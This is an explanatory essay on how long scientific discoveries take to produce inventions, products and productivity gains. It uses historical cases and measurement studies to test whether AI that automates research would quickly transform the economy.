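# Historical lags from scientific discovery to technological and economic impact

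## What a discovery-to-impact lag is and why it matters for AI forecasts

A discovery-to-impact lag is the time between a scientific discovery and a specified effect it has on the economy or society. Economists study these lags to understand growth, and energy researchers study them to judge how soon a new technology could cut emissions. These lags also matter in the debate over artificial intelligence, because some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy soon after it can do scientific research by itself. That expectation may be wrong if discoveries take decades to have an effect.

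The laser took decades to go from scientific principle to everyday use. In 1917 Albert Einstein described the principle, stimulated emission, in which a particle of light makes an excited atom give off a second, identical particle. Theodore Maiman built the first laser 43 years later, in 1960. Perkowitz's *From ray-gun to Blu-ray* reports that a laser first scanned a bar code at a supermarket checkout in 1974, the first compact disc came out in 1982, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable began operating in 1988, 71 years after Einstein's work.

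Doctors began using X-rays within weeks of their discovery. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them on 8 November 1895 and, according to *Medical Journalism in the West of England 1883-1970*, published before the end of the year. A Vienna newspaper broke the news on 5 January 1896. *Rectification* (Monville and Dondelinger, 2025) traces the medical uses that followed through newspapers and journals of the time. Edwin Frost took the first diagnostic X-ray in the United States on 3 February. On 7 and 8 February, John Cox and Robert Kirkpatrick in Montreal became the first in North America to guide surgery with X-rays. A surgeon in Munich had already used them to remove a needle from a patient's hand. A reviewer in a Bristol medical journal that year thought this speed typical of the age, writing that work that once took years now matured "in as many months" (reprinted in *Wisdom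 from the past*, 1971).

Equipment explains much of the difference. Röntgen found the rays with a Crookes tube, a glass vacuum tube that, according to *Medical Imaging*, other laboratories around the world quickly copied. Doctors needed the same tube, so nobody had to invent anything between the discovery and its first use, whereas Einstein's principle came with no device for applying it.

### Five dates

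A claim about a lag means little without its start and end points. The laser took 71 years if the clock runs from Einstein to the transatlantic cable. It took one year if the clock runs from Maiman's device to its first medical use, since doctors at Columbia University destroyed a tumour on a patient's retina with a ruby laser in 1961. Five dates keep such claims apart:

- Discovery is a new finding about how nature or a formal system works, and its date is normally that of its first publication.
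- Invention is the first working example of a device, material, drug or method.
- Commercial introduction is the first sale or routine use of a product based on an invention.
- Widespread adoption is the point at which a stated share of the people, firms or countries that could use a technology do use it. Diffusion is the spread that leads there.
- A measured productivity gain is the point at which economic statistics show more output from the same inputs because of the technology.

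Each date used to measure a lag involves a judgement. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found no agreed numerical definitions of invention, market introduction or widespread commercialisation in the literature, so they wrote their own. They date the invention of solar power to 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell, although physicists had established the photovoltaic effect, in which light produces an electric current, by the late 1870s. A year later Bell was using a panel of these cells to power telephone lines in Georgia, but Gross and colleagues put market introduction 37 years after invention because, for power generation, they count only the first commercial units that supplied a grid, in this case Germany's. Solar power was therefore the slowest of their technologies to reach the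 market, though it would have been one of the quickest if they had counted the first practical use.

Widespread adoption is even harder to define. Gross and colleagues date it to when the number of units in use first reaches 20% of its eventual peak, though they accept that 15% or even 50% would have been defensible. Other researchers have used 10% of the final market, or a quarter of the world's energy supply. For a technology that is still growing, the 20% rule has to use today's level instead of the eventual peak, which dates widespread adoption too early and makes the lag look shorter than it will in hindsight.

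The choice of discovery matters as much as the choice of end point. At a meeting described in *Basic research to world-changing applications can take 6 months* (Roberts, 2019), the chemist Ben Feringa traced the smartphone to work on transistors and display materials in the 1940s and 1950s, and put the lag at about 50 years. Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared in the discovery of the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, said that researchers had applied it within six months. But Feringa's figure ends at a mass-market product, while Charpentier's ends at a working laboratory technique, which counts as an invention on the five-date scheme.

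Participants' memories are a poor source for these dates. Michael Pupin, a physicist at Columbia College, wrote in 1923 that he had taken an X-ray photograph on 2 January 1896, three days before news of the discovery appeared in Vienna. Monville and Dondelinger found that in 1896 Pupin himself had dated his first experiments to 1 February, and that a famous image he later signed as his work from February 1896 is a forgery.

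The stages also overlap. Gross and colleagues stress that research continues long after a product goes on sale, cutting costs and improving performance even in mature technologies. Because the dates mark only when something first happened, they don't show when the previous kind of work stopped.

### Productivity and general-purpose technologies

The last of the five dates depends on a statistic called total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Both *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (2026) and *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credit the economist Robert Solow with the underlying method. In its simplest form, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, software), labour L and a level of productivity A:

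Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Growth in productivity is then what remains after subtracting the contributions of the two inputs:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × (growth of K) − (1 − α) × (growth of L)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and α is 0.4. Capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points for total factor productivity. In the United States, total factor productivity grew by about 0.8% a year on average from 1988 to 2022, according to official estimates that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew faster, at about 1.9% a year, and about half of that growth came from giving each worker more capital.

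Total factor productivity is a remainder, so it combines the effects of new technology, better management, skills learned on the job and anything else that nobody measured separately. No one can isolate the effect of a single discovery from it. A discovery can also raise output without raising total factor productivity much if firms benefit mainly by buying new machines, because the statistics count those machines as capital. The productivity date is therefore usually the least certain of the five. It also comes late. The economist Zvi Griliches found that even ordinary research and development spending takes several years to produce a measurable gain.

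The lag can be longer for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most of the economy uses and which prompt many further inventions. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such technologies as engines of growth whose effect depends on complementary innovation in the industries that adopt them. The lag of the original technology then includes the lags of the inventions it depends on. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later argued that productivity figures may look weak at first, because firms must redesign their processes, train people and reorganise work before gains become visible. *The Agentic Economy* applies both ideas to AI, which many economists regard as a general-purpose technology.

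### Why some forecasters date transformation by automated science

Forecasting when powerful AI will arrive requires choosing an event that counts as its arrival. The usual choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but definitions of AGI vary so much that Helen Toner (2026) recommends naming specific milestones instead.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that precipitates "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...". His more detailed definition gave three ways this could happen. AI might carry out all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives the transition.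 It might do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at a cost similar to employing people. Or a technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition directly.

The comparison concerns the size of the change, not its speed, though Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers often misunderstood it. The Industrial Revolution was slow by the standards of some AI forecasts. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that annual growth averaged below 3% and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. The definition also involves two dates that are easy to confuse, the year when AI capable of causing the transition exists and the year when the economy has changed. If the transition follows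 Karnofsky's route through science, a new technology has to be developed and spread between those dates.

In 2021 Karnofsky concentrated on that route in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, which introduced PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is any AI system or collection of systems that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". The science-automation milestone is the point at which AI can do all or nearly all of this work. It is broader than the automation of AI research alone, which is a milestone on Toner's list. It is defined by what AI can do, whether or not the rest of the economy has adopted it.

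Karnofsky chose this milestone because he saw human minds as the scarce input to innovation. Computers already help with research, but people still have to do part of it, and the number of people grows slowly. AI systems that could do every part would remove that limit, because their owners could copy them and run them faster. Some of the copies could work on better and cheaper AI, which would allow more copies and so more ideas. Karnofsky thought this loop could produce an explosion of scientific and technological progress. He concluded in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that the sooner PASTA arrives, the sooner the world could change radically.

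Leaders of AI companies have put similar weight on research. Erdil and Barnett, who dispute this view, attribute versions of it to three leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which were forms of research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to spread throughout the economy, much as the transistor did, but thinks its effect on scientific progress will probably exceed all its other effects.

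### The objection from historical lags

The history of slow discoveries suggests an objection to using automated science as the marker. Kapoor and Narayanan make a close relative of it against AGI. They argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden economic effects, because firms must still develop useful products, train workers and reorganise, and governments must still adapt their laws. They add that the production of new findings is not what holds science back. Applied to the science-automation milestone, the argument runs as follows:

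1. Scientific discoveries have usually taken decades to have large economic effects.
2. Most of that delay came from causes outside research, such as building factories, running trials, training workers, reorganising firms and changing laws.
3. AI that automated research would leave most of those causes in place.
4. Therefore AI could automate research long before it transforms the economy, and the date of the milestone would be a poor guide to the date of the transformation.

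Dated historical cases can test whether discoveries took decades to have an impact. The answer depends on which dates researchers compare and which discoveries they include. Gross and colleagues, for instance, deliberately studied only technologies that succeeded. A discovery that has never led to a product has no completed lag, so it can't be included in an average of completed lags.

The causes of the delay are also a historical question, but a harder one, because answering it requires dividing each lag among its causes and deciding where research ends. If research ends with a published finding, almost all of the delay comes after research. Karnofsky counted much more as research. The tasks he imagined for PASTA include designing experiments, critiquing blueprints and devising manufacturing processes, so a good part of the work between a discovery and its first product would count as research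 that AI had automated.

The claim that the remaining causes of lag would persist is a prediction. The historical record cannot settle it, because people did the research, engineering and adoption in every past case. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity and computing did. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. The order of events is also a prediction. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do everything researchers do.

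## How the whole lag has been measured

The objection from historical lags begins with the claim that scientific discoveries have usually taken decades to have large economic effects. Researchers have tested this claim in two ways. Some trace finished innovations back to the research behind them, and others look for a statistical link between research in one year and productivity many years later. Their estimates range from about 7 years to about 30, and much of the variation comes from how they define the start and end of the lag.

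### Tracing innovations back to their research

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began studying how much recent research had contributed to its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, a transport aircraft and a howitzer. They looked for improvements over the previous model and traced each one to "events", their word for a new idea and the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events. The teams classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. Basic research aimed at a particular problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design. Some undirected research, done simply to extend knowledge, took 20 years or more.

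The study's rules excluded most older science. The teams traced each technology back only to the development of the previous weapon, generally after 1945, although they accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935. They also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted the same as a better way of welding aluminium. The project's director, Raymond Isenson, acknowledged that undirected science had been of immense value over 50 years or more. He wrote that none of the scientific events could have happened without at least one of the great physical theories, such as thermodynamics or quantum mechanics.

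About 60% of the research events behind the Minuteman II missile, and 41% of those behind the Lance missile, happened after engineers had started developing the weapon. The lag in these cases was short because someone had asked for the result before the research was done.

Early findings from the project suggested that basic science had contributed little to new weapons. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, responded with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Researchers at the IIT Research Institute in Chicago traced five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). They set no time limit and went back as far as the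 1850s. Their history of ferrites, for example, ran from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events they identified were "non-mission" research, done without regard to any application, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The time limit explains part of the disagreement, and the TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 came from non-mission research, 20 from research aimed at a specific application and 10 from development. Of these, 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the application-oriented ones happened more than 20 years before the innovation. A 20-year limit would discard them, leaving 21 non-mission events, about 12 application-oriented ones and at most 10 from development. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about half. In Project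 Hindsight, however, undirected research accounted for well under 1% of events, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation.

According to a 2019 comparison in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, one group also studied improvements to established military equipment, while the other studied civilian products that were new at the time. The groups sorted their events by different rules, and each sponsor had an interest in the result. In the military histories, events became rarer well before the 20-year limit, which suggests that the limit did not hide much older work. Both findings could be right, because improving an existing missile may depend mostly on recent engineering, while a new kind of product depends on older science.

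Medicine has its own tracing studies. In *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science* (1976), Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps took the ten advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945 that specialists had ranked most important, and identified 529 key articles that had made them possible. They classed about 62% of these articles as basic research, and found that 41% reported work with no clinical aim at the time. They wanted to defend the funding of basic science, and the lags were incidental. Because they set no limit on how far back a history could go, the lags could be very long. Their history of the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, covered 306 years.

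Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat this work in 2003 and concluded that the method was not repeatable. They instead traced citations back through four generations of papers from five advances in the care of newborn babies. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, a substance that helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three advances. These lags depend on the decision to stop at four generations.

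Edwin Mansfield obtained a much shorter lag by asking companies. In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), he surveyed 76 American firms about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms estimated that a lack of recent academic research would have prevented or substantially delayed about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes. For these innovations, the average time from the academic research to commercial introduction was about seven years. Mansfield cited an earlier estimate of 7.2 years for 1953 to 1973. But he counted research as recent only if it had taken place within 15 years of the product's introduction, so the average excludes longer lags. His figure measures how quickly firms use new academic work when they use it soon, and does not measure how much they rely on older science.

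Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured a longer path in *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), which the cancer surgeon David Gorski quotes on the website Science-Based Medicine. They selected treatments whose benefits were reported in a clinical study published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. For each treatment, they found the earliest paper or patent on preparing, isolating or synthesising the substance. The median lag from that paper or patent to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases fell between 14 and 44 years.

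Treatments that later studies contradicted, or found less effective than first claimed, account for much of the long end of that range. Their median lag was 44 years, against about 17 for treatments whose benefits nobody had refuted. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for instance, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits from them. In such cases the lag is how long a substance existed before someone made a mistaken claim about it. The 17-year median is closer to what people usually mean by a lag from science to medicine, although it measures the time to a famous paper, not to routine use. Lags for the unrefuted treatments still ranged from 4 to 50 years.

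### The "17 years" of medical research

Health researchers and officials often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach medical practice. Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant examined this number in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011). They found 23 papers that had measured lags in health research, but few were comparable because they used different start and end points. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others from publication to a clinical guideline, and others from the synthesis of a drug to its approval. Only one estimate ended with the use of a treatment in practice.

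The figure of 17 years came from at least three sources that had measured different things:

- Balas and Boren (2000) estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding together separate studies of each stage.
- Grant's group found it as the typical time across four generations of papers on newborn care.
- Wratschko (2009) gave it as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it, with 10 years as the lower limit.

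Balas and Boren's total looks more precise than it is. One of the studies they added together found a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total became 17 to 23 years. Morris and colleagues also suggested that different methods might produce similar numbers because citation indexes, other records and people's memories all become less complete further back in time. Researchers may therefore miss the longest lags whatever they measure.

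Guidelines are also an unreliable end point, because doctors may ignore a guideline for years or adopt a treatment before any guideline recommends it. They gave heart attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

The choice of lag affects the estimated return on research. Using a lag of 17 years, health economists estimated that British public and charitable spending on cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005 returned 9% a year in health benefits alone. With a lag of 10 years the return rose to 13%, and with a lag of 25 years it fell to 6%. Each calculation covered the same treatments and patients, but the return fell with longer lags because later benefits are worth less to whoever paid for the research.

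### Estimates from productivity statistics

Tracing works best when a product has a clear ancestry. It tends to miss research that improves many products slightly, and it can't show how much a discovery added to output. Economists therefore compare a whole industry's or country's research with its later productivity. A typical model has two parts:

log A(t) = c + β × log K(t) + other influences

K(t) = w₀R(t) + w₁R(t−1) + w₂R(t−2) + … + wₙR(t−n)

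Here A(t) is productivity in year t, c is a constant and R is research spending, or sometimes a count of papers. K is the stock of useful knowledge from past research, and β is the percentage by which productivity rises when that stock rises by 1%. The weights w show how much each earlier year's research contributes to K. If w₂₀ is the largest, research has its greatest effect after 20 years. If the weights add up to 1, the average lag is 1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ and so on.

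Estimating the weights is difficult because research spending tends to grow steadily. If it rose by exactly 5% every year, spending ten years ago would always be 1.63 times spending 20 years ago, so the two series would be perfectly correlated. A model with a 10-year lag would then fit the productivity figures exactly as well as one with a 20-year lag. Researchers can distinguish between the two only when research changes irregularly, as it does with wartime interruptions, sudden expansions and budget cuts. Even then, a recession or an oil shock may affect productivity at the same time.

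Economists also have to choose how many years of past research to include. A model that allows for 50 years of effects needs research data going back 50 years before the first productivity figure. A model that covers fewer years excludes any longer effects. Most researchers assume that the weights on each past year's research follow a simple curve, because estimating 50 separate weights from a few decades of data would give results too imprecise to use.

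James Adams, in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth* (1990), measured research by the number of scientific papers instead of by spending. He counted papers by field and weighted them by the number of scientists from each field who worked in each of 18 American manufacturing industries. He then compared these stocks of knowledge with productivity growth from 1953 to 1980. Academic science took roughly 20 years to affect productivity in the industries that employed its specialists, and about 30 years when it reached an industry through other industries. Applied fields such as engineering and computer science had shorter lags, of up to about ten years. With lags of 20 to 30 years, the productivity figures depend on papers from the early 1920s to about 1960. The Second World War interrupted academic publishing in the middle of that period, so the estimate may depend heavily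 on that one interruption.

Agriculture offers a better record because the United States has funded research stations in its states since the nineteenth century and has separate productivity figures for each state. Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and two co-authors used data for 48 states from 1949 to 2002 in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (2011). In their preferred model, research had its greatest effect on productivity 24 years after the spending and some effect for up to 50 years. Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson had earlier used a model of American agriculture in which research had no effect for two years, a rising effect for the next seven, a constant effect for six and a declining effect for 20. The effect was therefore greatest between about 9 and 15 years after the spending, roughly a decade earlier than in the 2011 model.

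Economists who study industrial research often assume a much shorter lag, a practice that Alston, Pardey and two colleagues criticised in *Slow Magic* (2023). In one common model, research affects productivity at once and then loses 15% of its remaining effect each year. This gives an average lag of about six years, but that figure comes from the 15% rate, not from evidence about timing. Alston and his colleagues argue that research needs a period of development before it has any effect, in industry as well as in farming.

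In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens tried to separate the effect of research from everything else happening in the economy. They read the history of major changes in research funding at five US federal agencies since the Second World War and identified those that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They then estimated how far productivity had moved by each of the 15 years after such a change, treating each year separately so that they did not have to assume a shape for the lag. After an increase in non-defence research funding, business productivity responded little for several years and took most of a decade to rise clearly. They found no comparable effect for defence research.

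This method deals better with cause and effect, but it misses any benefit that arrives after the fifteenth year, including the greatest effect in Alston's model of agriculture. About 70 years of data also contain fewer than five separate 15-year periods, so a few unusual episodes can strongly influence the estimate. The method also measures the lag from when Congress approves the money, before anyone has discovered anything, whereas Adams measured it from the publication of papers.

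### Biases in the measurements

The choice of cases affects every tracing study. The Project Hindsight teams examined only technologies that had worked, as did Gross and colleagues in their study of energy. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues cite an earlier count, which Gorski quotes in Science-Based Medicine, of 101 very promising discoveries published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, only five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in extensive use. An average lag for the five would leave out the other 96, which had produced nothing licensed after at least 20 years. The median lag for all 101 must be longer than 20 years, and it may not exist, since more than half may never lead to a treatment. So if "usually" in the objection refers to all promising discoveries, a lag of decades is optimistic.

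The origin of an innovation is also a matter of choice. Bevacizumab is a cancer drug that restricts a tumour's blood supply by blocking VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. US regulators approved it in 2004. The lag depends on which earlier work counts as the discovery:

| Starting point | Year | Lag to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists isolate the gene for VEGF | 1989 | 15 years |
| Judah Folkman proposes treating cancer by attacking a tumour's blood supply | 1971 | 33 years |
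| Researchers suggest that tumours release a substance that makes blood vessels grow | 1939 | 65 years |

Each earlier start date roughly doubles the drug's measured lag. Gorski, writing in Science-Based Medicine, prefers to start from 1971 but accepts that others could dispute that choice. A fixed rule for choosing the start date makes cases comparable, but the result still depends on the rule. When Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started from the first description of any drug in the same class, their median lag rose from 24 to 27 years.

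Recent discoveries make lags look shorter than they are, because their slower effects have not happened yet. If half of all useful discoveries reached the market after 10 years and half after 40, the true average lag would be 25 years. But a researcher looking in 2010 at discoveries made since 1980 would find only products that took 10 years. Tracing products back to the discoveries behind them avoids this problem but creates another when science is growing. If the number of discoveries doubled every 15 years, there would have been four times as many 10 years ago as 40 years ago. Products reaching the market today would then include four that took 10 years for every one that took 40, and their average lag would be 16 years instead of 25.

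Averages have the opposite weakness, since a few very long lags can pull them up. A table in *How Is Science Done?* gives dates of conception and realisation for 18 innovations. The lags range from one month for medical X-rays to 56 years for photography, with a mean of 19 years and a median of 15.5. Adding Comroe and Dripps's 306-year history of the electrocardiogram would raise the mean to 34 years but the median only to 16.

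## From a scientific result to a working device

Estimates of the whole lag don't show how much of it falls in each stage. Researchers have studied the first stage, from discovery to invention, across many inventions by following citations from patents to scientific papers and by asking how much earlier each invention could have been made.

### Counting links between patents and papers

A patent application lists earlier work that bears on the invention, and the list sometimes includes scientific papers. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used these lists to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles. They gave each patent and each paper a distance, D, equal to the number of citations in the shortest chain between it and the other group. Clancy, in *How useful is science*, explains the rule for patents:

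- A patent that cites a paper has D = 1.
- A patent that cites no paper, but cites a patent with D = 1, has D = 2.
- A patent that cites neither, but cites a patent with D = 2, has D = 3, and so on.

For a paper, D is the number of citation links to the nearest patent. Suppose a 1999 patent application cites a 1992 computer science paper, which cites a 1985 mathematics paper. The computer science paper has D = 1 and a delay of seven years. If no patent cites the mathematics paper directly, that paper has D = 2 and a delay of 14 years.

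Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80% of papers with at least one citation led to a later patent through a chain of citations, and that 61% of patents led back to a paper. Most of these papers and patents were two to four steps from the other group. When a patent cited a paper directly, the mean delay between the paper's publication and the patent application was 6.66 years. The delay was about 20 years for papers six steps from a patent, and 23 years for patents six steps from a paper. The five extra steps back into science therefore added about 13 years, or 2.6 years each.

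The distance between papers and patents varied by field. Ramberg (2017) reports in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* that patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were the most likely to cite papers, while patents on simple objects such as locks and envelopes were the least likely. Patents rarely cited mathematics directly, but many drew on it through other papers. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) notes that patents in fast-changing technologies cite newer papers than patents in established ones.

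Jones told Ramberg that discoveries pay off in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". The data could hardly have shown otherwise, because they cover only papers from 1945 to 2013 and patents from 1976 to 2015. No delay could exceed 70 years, and a paper from 2005 could have a delay of at most ten. Einstein's 1917 paper on stimulated emission is too old to be included. The delays are also measured to the patent application rather than the payoff, and a product may take years more or never appear.

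### What a citation shows

A citation in a patent shows that someone thought a paper relevant to the invention, not that the inventor needed the paper or had even read it. *Discoverability matters* (2026) reviews research on this problem and finds that a citation may acknowledge work the inventor relied on, meet a legal duty to disclose earlier work, or supply background. Patent examiners add some of the citations.

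The measured lag between a paper and a patent that cites it can depend heavily on who added the citation. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) examined patents that cite research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The lag averaged 10.5 years overall, 11.8 years for citations from inventors and six years for citations from examiners.

Energy patents suggest that this stage has become longer. Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, extended earlier work by the economist David Popp to more than 190,000 patent applications filed between 1970 and 2015. They separated "clean" ways of producing energy from "dirty" ones and measured the average age of the papers that each group cited:

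| Period of application | Clean energy | Dirty energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1989 | 4.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 1990s | 5.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2000s | 6.8 years | 9.1 years |
| 2010–2015 | 8.4 years | 11.4 years |

These averages cover a small minority of inventions, because only about 5% of the clean patents and 2% of the dirty ones cited any paper that the researchers could trace. Perrons and colleagues also note that many inventions are never patented, and that a patent doesn't guarantee a working device. They still conclude that a significant part of the delay in energy comes before the industry's high capital costs matter. If they are right, the second premise of the objection from historical lags (that most of the delay comes from causes outside research) is weaker for energy than it looks.

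Some of the increase may come from longer citation lists, which have more room for old papers. Among clean patents that cited any papers, the average number cited rose from about three in the first period to seven or eight in the last. The study of human-computer interaction also measured the age of the newest paper that each patent cited. That lag had grown too, so longer lists can't be the whole explanation in that field.

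*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) found the opposite trend among medical papers that other scientists ignored for years before taking them up. After 1990, the time from publication to a paper's first citation in a patent fell by about 7% a year. By about 2002, it had dropped below five years for papers that scientists had ignored for five years, so inventors were often using the work before other scientists noticed it. The study links the fall mainly to growth in the number of patents and in their citations to papers. More citation could produce both trends, because a paper would get its first citation sooner while the average patent cited more old work.

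### How much earlier inventions could have been made

Patent citations can't show whether an invention came as soon as it was possible. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how much earlier people could have built each of 190 inventions. Claude gave dates for 166. By its estimates, more than half of these were built within ten years of when they would have been straightforward to build, and missing technology held inventions back more often than missing science did.

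Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) says that powered flight needed an engine that produced a lot of power for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, a little over 20 years after the engines appeared and about 15 years after flight became feasible.

If Potter's result is right, a long lag between a discovery and an invention usually means that inventors were waiting for some other invention. Developing that other invention would count as technological research in Karnofsky's broad sense, so AI that could do all such research might shorten the lag. But the AI would have to develop the missing engine or material as well as think of the invention that used it.

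The evidence is weaker than the number of inventions suggests, because every date is one model's judgement about something that never happened. The model's training data include how each invention turned out, so it may underestimate how hard the last step looked beforehand. The data also include histories that tend to present each invention as following naturally from its predecessors. If all 24 inventions without dates had been long overdue, the share that were invented within ten years of becoming straightforward could fall below half.

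### The laser

The laser seems to be an exception to Potter's pattern. According to an American Institute of Physics exhibit, scientists could have built one in the 1930s, at least 20 years before Maiman built his in 1960.

Stimulated emission amplifies light only if more atoms are in the excited state than in the lower one. An excited atom can add a particle of light to a passing beam, but an atom in the lower state can absorb one. In matter at an even temperature, the ratio between the two groups is roughly

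N₂ / N₁ = e^(−hf / kT)

where N₂ is the number of excited atoms, N₁ the number in the lower state, f the frequency of the radiation, T the temperature, and h and k physical constants. For the red light of Maiman's laser at room temperature, the ratio is about 1 to 10³⁰. A beam passing through the material would therefore meet almost nothing except atoms that could absorb it.

According to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*, physicists in the 1920s confirmed that stimulated emission existed but considered it only of academic interest. They expected atoms to remain in their ordinary distribution across energy levels, where the effect is negligible. The Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed using it to amplify light in 1939 but did not pursue the idea.

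The first device used microwaves, which have a much lower frequency. For microwaves with a wavelength of 1.25 cm, the same formula gives about 996 excited molecules for every 1,000 in the lower state, so a physicist only has to remove the unexcited ones. In 1951 Charles Townes of Columbia University proposed doing this with ammonia and collecting the excited molecules in a resonant cavity, a chamber in which the waves build up as they reflect from the walls. In 1954 he and his colleagues had a working device, which they called a maser. Wartime radar had given physicists the equipment and skills they needed, and the American armed services kept funding microwave research at universities after the war.

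Physicists then doubted that the maser would work with light, for two reasons (Bromberg, *The Birth of the Laser*, 1988). Excited atoms spontaneously lose energy faster at higher frequencies, so physicists feared that a laser would need too much power. Masers also used cavities about as large as the wavelength, and nobody could make one small enough for light.

Townes worked through the equations in 1957 and found that visible light would need no more excited atoms than the maser did. The cavity could also be much larger than the wavelength. His brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories suggested placing a mirror at each end and leaving the sides open, so that only light travelling along the axis would build up. They published the design in December 1958, and several laboratories began trying to build it.

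Money was not a constraint. One small company, TRG, asked the Pentagon's new research agency for $300,000 and received $999,000. Maiman, working on company funds at Hughes Research Laboratories, succeeded first because he doubted a published measurement implying that ruby converted only about 1% of the light it absorbed into a useful form. Schawlow had also rejected the pale ruby that Maiman wanted to use. Maiman measured the efficiency himself, found it was much higher, and built a laser from a ruby rod and a photographic flashlamp. By the end of 1960, Bromberg reports, researchers had built five different kinds of laser.

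Maiman's laser came 43 years after Einstein's paper, and 34 of those years passed before Townes proposed the maser. Building the maser took three years, Townes needed another three to see how the principle could work with light, and the laser itself took less than three. During the first 34 years, few people knew both the physics of excited atoms and the engineering of oscillators, and those who knew the physics had little reason to think a device was possible. Factories, regulations and customers played no part in that delay. Abundant automated research could plausibly shorten a gap of this kind by testing neglected combinations of known results. This assumes that the laser was feasible in the 1930s, which is a judgement made in hindsight.

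Companies were selling lasers by 1961, but the market was tiny. Rose and Hogan (2019), in *A History of the Laser*, cite an estimate of $1 million in annual sales in early 1963, against more than $12.9 billion in 2018. Most of the large uses needed a different laser from Maiman's:

| Use | Type of laser and date | First use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye surgery | Ruby, 1960 | 1961 | 1 year |
| Supermarket scanner | Red helium-neon, 1962 | 1974 | 12 years |
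| Commercial fibre-optic link | Room-temperature semiconductor, 1970 | 1977 | 7 years |
| Compact disc | Room-temperature semiconductor, 1970 | 1982 | 12 years |

The first semiconductor lasers, in 1962, worked only in pulses and at very low temperatures. Physicists took eight years to make one that ran continuously at room temperature, and the early examples failed within seconds or hours. Fibre optics also needed better glass. In 1966 Charles Kao calculated that a fibre of the purest glass could carry a signal 100 km, when existing fibres managed about 20 metres. The commercial link that opened under Chicago in 1977 therefore depended on further research into both lasers and glass, and measuring its lag from 1917 or 1960 obscures that work.

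### When technology came first

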